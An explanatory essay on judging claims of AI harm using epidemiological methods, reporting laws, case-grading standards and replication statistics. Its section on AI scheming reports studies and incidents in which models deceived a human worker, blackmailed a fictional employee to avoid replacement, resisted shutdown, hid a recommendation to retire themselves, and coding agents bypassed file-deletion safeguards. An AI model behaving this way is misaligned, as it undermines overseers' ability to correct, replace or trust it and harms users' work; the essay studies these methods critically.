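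AI companies test their models, but mostly by scoring the answers, as OpenAI did for conversations about suicide, rather than by following users to see who falls ill. So a lack of known harm is less reassuring for a chatbot than for a vaccine. This doesn't make any particular claim of harm from chatbots true, and without trials the benefits are uncertain too.

AI systems also change much faster than vaccines. The Danish MMR studies could follow children for years because the vaccine stayed much the same. A chatbot user may move from one model to another within months, as the San Francisco woman did, and the *DelusionEval* tests found large differences between models. If one version of a chatbot raises the risk of some harm by 50% and the next doesn't raise it, a study of people who spent half their time with each would find an increase of about 25%, which is wrong for both versions. Slow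 reporting makes this worse. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. After a delay that long, a chatbot's maker may have replaced the model.

In other ways AI is easier to investigate. A chatbot leaves a transcript and an AI agent may leave thousands of logged actions, whereas a vaccine leaves no record of what it did in the body. Researchers can also replay a conversation to a model, as in *DelusionEval*. This is a kind of rechallenge that endangers no one, because it tests the model rather than the person.

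Finding a comparison group for chatbot users is harder. About 18% of the children in the first Danish MMR study were unvaccinated, which gave researchers nearly 100,000 children for comparison. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* cites estimates that more than 987 million people use chatbots, including about 64% of American teenagers. The other 36% of teenagers may differ from users in schooling, parental rules or loneliness. The self-controlled design that worked for RotaShield doesn't help much either, because someone who talks to a chatbot every day has no unexposed days for comparison.

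For some AI harms, researchers can't count the users. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate how widely people use deepfake software from the number of "stars" that eight projects had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars measure programmers' interest, which may have little to do with how many criminals use the software.

AI companies could avoid the comparison problem by running randomised trials. By Morris's figures, detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 illness takes more than 250,000 people in each group. Two groups of that size would make up about 0.06% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Once a new safeguard is ready, OpenAI could introduce it for a random half of those users a few months before the rest. Some people would get the protection later than they otherwise might, as they would in any gradual release.

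OpenAI knows what people type but not whether they later go into hospital, and hospitals don't have their patients' chat records. No register like Denmark's links chatbot use to illness, and creating one would mean giving someone access to very private records.

AI developers also control far more of the evidence than vaccine manufacturers do. Chatbot companies hold the usage figures, most of the complete logs and the tools that flag troubled conversations. Even a cooperative company can supply incomplete evidence, as OpenAI did with its first batch of transcripts for METR's investigators.

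### Whether the comparison favours AI companies

A parent whose child died after months of conversations with a chatbot could reasonably resent seeing the case discussed alongside MMR. Most people now take "vaccine scare" to mean a false alarm, so the comparison suggests that the parent is wrong before anyone has examined the evidence. It also gives companies a convenient reply, because they can ask for controlled studies that nobody can carry out without their data. The whooping cough vaccine question took about thirty years to settle, and companies can wait much longer than a family can.

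Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* compares the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, with earlier suits that blamed suicides on rock songs, a video game and a television series, most of which failed. The article makes a strong point that news reports often quoted an ambiguous line from the chatbot without the rest of the message, which was a plea to the boy not to consider suicide. But it also treats a later, more troubling exchange as innocent role play, which is a guess. The old lawsuits are a poor guide too, because a chatbot responds to what a particular child has just told it, while a song is the same for every listener.

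He also admits that good research is scarce and that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people. If he is right, it was too early to call the claim either a panic or proven.

RotaShield is the best answer to the objection. Epidemiologists used these same methods to confirm its harm, although the first crude ratio had favoured the manufacturer. The CDC acted before its main study was finished. An investigator who ignored background rates and missing reports would have been less able to help the injured infants.

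But the CDC could get hospital and vaccination records without the manufacturer's permission. Nobody outside the AI companies has similar access to chat logs, and the objection is right on this point. It is fair to demand controlled studies only if independent researchers can get the data to do them. Until they can, a company shouldn't be able to cite the lack of such studies as evidence that its product is safe.

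### Thalidomide and tobacco

Some people prefer a comparison with thalidomide, the morning sickness drug. In Open Forum, the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon, who helped review the 71 news articles about chatbots, notes that the first reports of birth defects came before epidemiologists confirmed the cause. He thinks something similar may be happening with AI and mental health.

Thalidomide shows that anecdotes can be the first sign of a disaster. But the limb defects it caused were so rare that a doctor who saw a few cases knew something was badly wrong, as blood specialists did with the clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Psychosis and suicide are too common for a few cases to stand out that way. Thalidomide is a better model for harms that almost never happen without AI, such as hundreds of software agents breaking into a company during a test.

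Tobacco is the closer match for claims that a daily habit does slow damage, including the claim that relying on ChatGPT gradually weakens people's ability to think. Smoking takes years to cause lung cancer, so there is no cluster of cases soon after people start smoking that would reveal the cause.

Smoking also shows that researchers can study something nearly everyone does. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, and heavy smoking was more common among the cancer patients. Researchers could compare heavy and light chatbot users in the same way, but the results would be harder to interpret. Loneliness or early psychosis may well make people talk to a chatbot more, whereas lung cancer doesn't make people take up smoking decades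 earlier.

The tobacco companies' conduct is also a fair warning, since they spent decades publicly disputing evidence that their products killed people. But by then several controlled studies had found the link. Nobody has yet done the equivalent of Doll and Hill's study for lasting mental decline from chatbots, so AI companies have no comparable body of evidence to deny.

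## A standard for reporting cases of AI harm

Thalidomide showed that a few case reports can be worth acting on, but only if they include enough detail for others to check. Doctors have separate tools for describing a case, judging a collection of cases, deciding whether an event happened and deciding what caused it. The forms now used to report AI harm cover the description fairly well but the other three tasks much less well.

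### Describing cases in medicine

An international group led by Joel Gagnier published the CARE guideline for case reports in 2013. Its 13-item checklist includes the patient's history, a timeline, the other diagnoses the doctors considered, the treatment and what happened afterwards. It also includes the patient's view of events and her consent to publication. The checklist covers only completeness, so a report could satisfy all 13 items and still describe a coincidence.

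Checklists for case series focus more on how researchers chose the patients. One from JBI, an Australian research organisation, covers whether they took patients consecutively and included all of them. A 2018 tool by Murad and colleagues adds whether they ruled out other causes and followed patients for long enough. The 1974 whooping cough series would have done badly, because it left out several children who had recovered. Wakefield's MMR paper falsely described its patients as consecutive, so it would have done better than it should have. A checklist doesn't reveal false answers, but it requires answers that others can check later.

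The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of vaccine safety researchers, writes case definitions with levels of certainty. Its definition of intussusception, the folded bowel that RotaShield caused, works roughly like this:

- Level 1: surgery, suitable imaging or an autopsy showed one part of the bowel inside another.
- Level 2: nobody obtained that proof, but the child had two major signs, such as an obstructed bowel and blood in the stool, or one major sign and three minor ones.
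- Level 3: the child had at least four minor signs, such as vomiting, pallor and lethargy.

Reports with too little information go into a separate category. The levels describe how sure doctors can be of the diagnosis, so a level 3 case may be as serious as a level 1 case. The definition also leaves out the time since vaccination. If only illnesses within a week of a dose counted as cases, the timing of every case would look suspicious, whatever its cause.

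### Following one infant through the WHO method

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a method for judging whether a vaccine caused a particular event. Investigators first confirm the diagnosis and then work through four questions. Take an infant who needed surgery for intussusception five days after her first dose of RotaShield, and suppose investigators had used the method in July 1999:

1. Is there strong evidence of another cause? The surgeon found no tumour or malformation that would explain the blockage, so no.
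2. Do researchers already know that the vaccine can cause this event? In July 1999 they suspected it but did not know.
3. Is there strong evidence against a link? No.
4. What do other facts suggest, such as timing and the background rate? The timing fits, but some unvaccinated infants get intussusception too.

The verdict would be "indeterminate", in a subgroup for events that may be new effects of the vaccine. Two years later, Murphy and colleagues showed that the vaccine greatly raised the risk three to seven days after a first dose. That finding would change the answer to the second question to yes and the verdict to "consistent with causal association".

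The infant's diagnosis was at Brighton level 1 in both years, but the judgement about its cause depended on studies of other children. This is the main reason to grade the event and the cause separately.

Jacob Puliyel, an Indian paediatrician, has criticised the method because a harm that nobody has yet established can't receive the top grade. His criticism is fair if officials treat "indeterminate" as "no". But WHO advises pooling such cases to look for a signal, and the CDC suspended RotaShield when the evidence was at about that stage.

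### What counts as an AI incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. This is close to the VAERS rule, since nobody has to show that the system caused the event.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, so calling an event an incident implies that the AI system led to the harm. But the OECD's incident monitor applies that definition to unverified news articles. A reader could reasonably assume that someone had established the cause of each incident, when the only evidence may be a news story that the AI Incident Database records as an allegation.

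The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in similar terms. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses.

California's law SB 53 is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" must be one of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
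- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

One person's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would not normally qualify under *California SB 53* (2025). The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception, and OpenAI could dispute whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The law also excludes from catastrophic risk any harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, so someone has to judge the cause before deciding whether the exclusion applies.

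### Which duties are in force

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two days if critical infrastructure has failed.

The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as in force for AI in certain regulated products. It probably covers very little so far, because in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes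 significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030.

Ordinary chatbots are not on the high-risk list, so the more relevant duty for them is in Article 55, which requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, this duty has applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Those models include GPT-4o, which is the model in many of the American lawsuits.

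California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but doesn't apply until 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

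| Definition or form | Who reports | What the report contains about cause | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | An allegation that a system was involved | Voluntary |
| OECD common framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and what kind of failure occurred | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A link that is established, reasonably likely or, for a death, suspected | In force, but probably covers few systems |
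| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The likely cause at first, and the root cause in a final report | In force, with extra time for older models |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, and the public if they wish | No evidence of cause | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same definition of an incident as California's | Starts in 2027 |
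| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Developers, users or others | Suspected contributing factors | Proposal |

### How the forms handle cause

California law requires an incident report to include only four things, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That may be enough for an emergency office deciding whom to call, but it is far too little for anyone trying to work out later what happened.

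The OECD's framework covers cause in the most detail. Reporters can choose among categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. These details are useful, but they record the reporter's opinion, and someone who ticks "direct cause" does not have to explain how they ruled out coincidence.

Sidhu and colleagues' template is better at separating observation from explanation. Reporters describe what the system did, with an instruction to "avoid causal explanations", and list suspected factors in a separate section. They mark dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, and they must give the model's version. But the template has no field for how the reporter found the case, how many people used the system without harm, or whether the reporter is suing the company.

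Article 73 has a different problem, which is that the company whose product is under suspicion makes the first judgement about cause, one case at a time. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and an incident counts as serious only if the system led to the harm.

This works for an industrial robot that crushes someone's hand, but it could miss an increase in a common illness. Suppose again that chatbots raised the number of first episodes of psychosis among users from 160,000 to 168,000 a year. One case in 21 would be due to a chatbot. Companies that examined each case honestly could conclude every time that their product was probably not responsible, and report none of the 8,000 cases that chatbots had caused.

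Requiring a report for every case would not solve this, because regulators would receive 168,000 reports a year, nearly all of coincidences. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague duties can overwhelm a reporting system with poor data. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. That seems right for rare, distinctive failures. For common illnesses, regulators would learn more from regular counts of users and troubled conversations than from individual reports.

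### A minimum standard

The seven items below were compiled for this reference from the medical tools and the AI forms. No regulator or journal has adopted them. They are meant for anyone who publishes a claim that AI caused harm, whether the claim concerns one person or thousands of cyberattacks.

1. A case definition, written before anyone starts counting. It should state the outcome, what use of AI qualifies, and the period. Mengesha and colleagues offer a helpful formula: among a given group with a given exposure, how many harmful events occur in a given time? For example, among adults who use a chatbot daily, how many enter hospital with a first episode of psychosis each year?
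2. How the cases were found, how many were excluded, and why.
3. Complete logs, with the exact model version and settings.
4. Other possible causes, with the evidence for and against each, including any that nobody investigated.
5. Exposure and the background rate, or a plain statement that they are unknown.
6. Financial and legal interests, including who paid for the work, who sells a related product and who is suing.
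7. Two separate grades, one for certainty of the event and one for certainty of the cause.

The second item would have required Wakefield's team to mention the three families the MMR paper left out. Those families reported longer intervals between vaccination and first symptoms, and including them would have removed much of the paper's apparent pattern.

The third item requires more than a product name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days, so "GPT-4o" could mean the model before, during or after that update. A chatbot's replies may also depend on hidden instructions from the company, on what it has stored about the user, and on a setting that controls how much its answers vary at random.

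A rough range for exposure is better than no estimate, but Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts against giving one when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. If a deepfake tool could have anywhere from 1,000 to a million users, any rate of harm per user would be guesswork.

The two grades could work as follows:

| Certainty of the event | Certainty of cause |
|---|---|
| 1: Complete records confirm both the harm and what the AI system did | A: Good evidence that the system caused or contributed to the harm |
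| 2: Partial records, or records selected by one side, support the account | B: The system may have contributed, but other explanations remain |
| 3: Someone's account, without records | C: Good evidence that something else explains the harm |
| Unclassifiable: too little information | Unclassifiable: too little information |

A case could then be 1B, meaning that the event is certain but its cause is not. The Hugging Face break-in would be 1A, because the two companies' records matched. Grading the event first can also avoid a lot of argument. It would have excluded the twins in the 1974 series who never had the whooping cough vaccine, so no one would have needed to debate whether it had injured them.

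Incident databases already use words such as "allegedly", but one word can't show which part of a claim is in doubt. In a report that a chatbot "allegedly drove a man to suicide", the death may be certain, the conversation partly documented and the cause unknown.

### Applying it to two cases

The San Francisco case report and the paper attributing 80% of ransomware attacks to AI are very different kinds of evidence, so they make a reasonable test of whether the items work beyond medicine.

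| Item | San Francisco case report | Ransomware paper |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Psychiatrists diagnosed psychosis, but "AI psychosis" has no agreed definition | None for an "AI-enabled" group or attack |
| Finding and excluding cases | One patient who came to hospital | Ten selected groups, with no stated reason for excluding others |
| Logs, version and settings | Psychiatrists read the chat log and named both models | None for any individual attack |
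| Other causes | Discussed in detail | Not considered |
| Exposure and background rate | No rate possible from one patient | A total of attacks, but only from the selected groups |
| Interests | Journals normally require disclosure from authors, but not about a patient's legal claims | Two researchers' employer named, but no funding on the title page |
| Certainty of event | 1 for the first episode | Unclassifiable for nearly all attacks |
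| Certainty of cause | B | Unclassifiable |

The case report does well because it meets the third and fourth items. The psychiatrists had the conversation itself and were open about the other possible causes. No amount of detail about this one patient could have settled what caused her psychosis, so grade B is not a criticism of their work. The missing exposure figure matters little unless someone uses her case to claim that chatbots often cause psychosis.

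The log could still be more useful to outsiders. Readers have to rely on the psychiatrists' choice of quotations, and the names GPT-4o and GPT-5 don't identify the exact versions or settings.

The ransomware paper fails the first item because it doesn't state what would count as evidence of AI in an attack. If Siegel and colleagues had done so, they would have had to label almost all of their 2,811 attacks "unknown" and could not have published the 80% figure. Only FunkSec's 74 attacks had a source that might have justified another label. Labeling the rest "unknown" would rightly leave open the possibility that AI was common in ransomware.

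The standard also needs testing on a real harm, because one that only weeded out weak claims would be dangerous. The CDC's July 1999 report on RotaShield would have met most of the requirements, since it included confirmed diagnoses, the number of doses and a background rate. It would have received an event grade of 1 and a cause grade of B, and the CDC was still right to suspend the vaccine, so grade B should never be an automatic reason to wait.

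### Who should have to supply the evidence

A bereaved parent can't be expected to know the background rate of suicide or the version number of a chatbot. If a reporting system required all seven items from everyone, reports would come mainly from companies and from families with lawyers. In a first report, members of the public should only have to say what happened, roughly when, which product was involved and how to contact them. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to every other question.

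Investigators and the company are responsible for the rest of the work. Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one, and Sidhu and colleagues' template links initial, follow-up and final reports with a single number. Reports from people are worth this effort even when companies monitor their systems automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

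Privacy is a harder problem, because the details that make a chat log useful as evidence are also intimate. A log may contain a person's diagnoses, sexual history and complaints about relatives who never agreed to appear in it. Removing names is not always enough, since someone who knows the family may recognise them from the details. A person who has died can't consent, and relatives may disagree about what to release.

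Complete logs therefore shouldn't have to be public. An independent reviewer could read the whole log, confirm that the published extracts are fair, and report facts such as how often the chatbot suggested a helpline. METR's investigators did something similar at OpenAI, although the company could remove confidential material from their report. The reviewer should not work for either side in a lawsuit. Readers who distrust the reviewer would have no way to check the findings, but this is better than having only a family's extracts while the company says nothing.

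Privacy rules can also destroy evidence. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data makes it harder to trace an incident afterwards. A sensible compromise would be to delete conversations on the usual schedule but preserve the relevant ones, along with the model version and settings, as soon as someone reports a death or serious injury. The copies should be stored so that any later changes can be detected.

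Companies have little reason to report cases of AI harm voluntarily. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they rarely share it because a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone would be useful evidence for an opposing lawyer. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

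He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, and a company that fears its own records may otherwise stop keeping them. But it would leave families and outside researchers no better informed, and they are the people who most need the records when the company denies responsibility.

American aviation offers a better model. Courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a suit for damages, but the facts its investigators collected remain available. AI law could likewise protect a company's analysis of an incident without protecting the chat logs. Companies could then write honestly about what went wrong, and a family could still prove what the chatbot wrote.

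Current laws give outsiders little access to incident reports. California exempted them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that European authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive.

Under the July 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office can order companies whose AI systems it supervises to explain those systems, give access to them and retain relevant data. These powers are for checking whether companies are obeying the law, so they give independent researchers no right to see the material. But a retention order issued soon after a death could prevent evidence from being lost before anyone has examined it.

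## Replication tests and thresholds for action

Even a complete and carefully graded case report may describe something that happened only once, or by coincidence. The next step is replication, an independent test of the same claim with new data or new runs of an AI system. For AI, replication can take three forms.

| Kind of replication | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the system | Give the same model the same input many times | Whether the system really behaves this way, and how often |
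| Repeating a human study | Follow the same procedure with new people | Whether using the system affects people this way |
| Checking other records | Look for the same pattern in a second population or set of records | Whether it happens outside the place where someone first noticed it |

A claim can pass one test and fail another. A thousand reruns could show that a chatbot reliably endorses delusions without showing that anyone becomes ill as a result.

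### Running the system again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get nine safe answers and then a dangerous one. A sceptic who asks once and gets a safe answer has learned very little. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, ten tries will all produce safe answers about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Researchers need to count runs as well as failures, and to say what they are counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and on one of the four prompts only about half the responses went wrong. Readers therefore can't work out the share of bad responses, which is the figure that matters to users.

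The scoring method can also change the result. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took one set of model answers and varied the AI judge that scored them and the cut-off for a bad answer. The share of answers that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two laboratories could therefore report rates that differ more than threefold for the same answers, so anyone repeating a test should score the old and new answers with the same judge and cut-off.

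When a company retires a model version that only it could run, nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. Testing the model's successor shows whether the problem persists, but if the successor doesn't have the problem, the original claim could still be true. Companies could keep retired versions for investigators, as vaccine makers keep samples from each batch.

Long conversations are the hardest to rerun. If researchers replay a user's messages exactly, the new model's second reply may differ from the original, and the user's third message may make no sense. The *DelusionEval* tests avoided this by generating only one new reply at a time, but this can't show where a whole conversation would have gone. A simulated user can keep the conversation going, provided it behaves enough like a real one. Either way, a conversation of a hundred messages counts as one trial. Kaur likewise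 counts an expert's hundred attempts to break a model's safeguards as a single test when each attempt is adapted to the last reply.

### What clean runs rule out

If testers run a system *n* times and see no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

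By this rule, 300 runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate near 1%. They provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, because 300 runs would miss it 99.97% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the number of failures to expect in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. The table uses 800 million conversations a week, assuming one for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

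| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Weekly failures at that bound | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 8 million | 99.97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 24,000 | 90% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 800 | 5% |

Even very large tests can leave the failure rate unknown. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), two models had no failures on some types of question in 100,000 runs, so the researchers could not reliably estimate how often the models fail on those types.

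The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts often come in groups of near-copies. If each group has 25 prompts and the answers within it have a correlation of only 0.1, then by Kaur's formula 300 prompts provide only as much information as about 88 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

Clean results, meaning tests with no failures, can still be good evidence about common failures. Kaur considers a 520-prompt test meant to distinguish a risky model from one that fails half as often. If the risky model fails on 1% of prompts, a clean result cuts the odds that the tested model is the risky one by a factor of about 14. If the risky model fails on 0.1% of prompts, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3.

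Using better testers is one way to learn about rare failures without millions of runs. Suppose a team can break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one-ninth of what they were. But the team must first show its skill on a model known to be unsafe, and the result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Another method, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), measures the small probability of a harmful answer to each test query and uses those probabilities to forecast the worst cases among the far larger number of queries after release.

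### New people and new records

Human studies in psychology often fail to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large 2015 project that repeated published experiments. Of the originals, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

A repeat study should be bigger than the original so that it can detect a smaller effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. If the true effect of ChatGPT on brain connectivity is half of what psychologists call medium-sized, a simple comparison of two groups would need a total of about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas the MIT study had 54. The new participants would probably also use a newer chatbot, so a failure to replicate could mean that the first result was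 wrong or that the product had changed.

Checking other records is often quicker, as it was for the CDC before it suspended RotaShield. The second set of records should have different weaknesses from the first. Hospital records would test a collection of news stories about suicides linked to chatbots better than more news stories would, because they don't depend on which deaths editors chose to cover.

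### The dispute over AI scheming

Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In 2024 and 2025, several laboratories reported experiments in which models appeared to do this. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argued that much of this research was repeating the mistakes of scientists in the 1970s who believed they were teaching apes to use language.

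A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers noted such successes without working out how often they would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes, had too few hypotheses and control conditions, was unclear in its theory, and exaggerated its interpretations. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hires a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that he will solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. A study of models cheating at chess defined "hacks" to include unexpected moves, which could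 simply have been bad ones.

In some shutdown experiments, a model receives conflicting instructions to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down. One useful suggestion is to run a control in which researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the first result is evidence of confusion over conflicting instructions, not of a drive for self-preservation. Gupta and colleagues report that a later investigation traced much of one model's apparent resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

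Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collects replies from researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that critics were grouping his work with weaker studies, though Summerfield and colleagues had praised his experiment for comparing a model led to expect retraining with a control that was not. Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said he had set out to make a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". His team kept closing off the model's other options, although the model could always have accepted being replaced.

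David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took the critique as proof that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines". That goes further than the critique, which argues for better methods because the risk may be serious.

Lynch's demonstration and the critique are compatible. One blackmail message is enough, without a control group, to refute the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, but it can't show how often the model would do this in an ordinary office, or why.

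*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a later study also from the AI Security Institute, was more rigorous. The researchers registered it in advance and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant sorting messages for a chief executive could hide a recommendation to discontinue the AI. The researchers independently varied six features that should matter to a scheming AI, such as a threat of replacement, and six that should not, such as the date. The two groups of features explained misbehaviour about equally well. More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's, though this varied a lot from model to model.

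Järviniemi and colleagues also had to avoid circular analysis. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust them. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until it misbehaves in 10 runs out of 100. They then remove the threat, and misbehaviour falls to 4. Some of that drop would occur even if the threat made no difference, because they had tuned every other detail to the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning their scenarios on random mixtures of conditions.

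*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) checked the laboratory claims against a second set of records. The researchers searched 183,420 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so publicity probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though growing use of agents might.

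Dividing 698 by 183,420 would not give a rate of scheming, because people post the conversations that alarm them. But the posts come from real use, and the experiments add the controls that the posts lack. Finding similar behaviour in both makes it harder to dismiss as a product of contrived stories. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is further evidence, since nobody had written a plot for the agents to follow. The attack doesn't make the early studies any better, even if their claims are true.

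### Fixing the test in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro shows why experiments on AI need it. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. She could have concluded that models show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on which combinations she reported.

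A psychologist can't afford to run an experiment 2,430 times, but a run on a chatbot takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro's template calls for researchers to register the full prompts, the exact model version, the rules for discarding answers and the number of prompts they tried beforehand. Researchers may choose a prompt because it gave the result they expected, so the last item is important.

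Preregistration has a weakness in tests of AI systems that it doesn't have in medicine, because someone could run the whole experiment in an afternoon, see the result and register the "plan" the next morning. Replication by a second team that had no part in choosing the prompts is better protection.

The plan should also include a comparison that could count against the hypothesis. Researchers studying emergent misalignment train a model on narrow harmful data and look for wider bad behaviour. Gupta and colleagues trained one on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Without this comparison, a laboratory that found 6% after training on harmful data would not know that its result meant little, because harmless data had produced nearly the same rate.

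### Choosing a threshold

No test separates true claims from false ones perfectly, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose officials receive 200 claims of AI harm, 20 of them true, and can apply a loose or a strict standard of evidence.

| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass | 18 | 12 |
| False claims that pass | 36 | 9 |
| True claims missed | 2 | 8 |
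| Share of passing claims that are true | 33% | 57% |

Most of the claims that pass the strict rule are true, which makes it look more scientific. Compared with the loose rule, it raises 27 fewer false alarms but misses six more real harms. The loose rule is therefore better whenever missing a real harm is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm (27 ÷ 6).

Suppose a missed harm does 10 units of damage. A false alarm might do 1 unit of damage if it leads to a warning, and 10 if it leads to the withdrawal of a useful product.

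| Response | Total cost, loose rule | Total cost, strict rule | Total cost of ignoring every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 56 | 89 | 200 |
| Withdrawal | 380 | 170 | 200 |

The loose rule is better for warnings, but the strict rule is better for withdrawals, where the loose rule would be worse than doing nothing. Severity can change the result for withdrawals. If each missed harm counted as 100 units of loss, the loose rule would lead to a total loss of 560, against 890 for the strict rule. Reversibility also matters, because a miss does more damage when the injury is permanent, and a false alarm does less when officials can lift the restriction next month.

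The answer also depends on how many claims are true. If only 2 of the 200 were true and the rules were equally accurate, the loose rule would be better only if a miss did about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. Nobody knows what share of claims about AI harm are true, so officials have to guess and should publish their guess.

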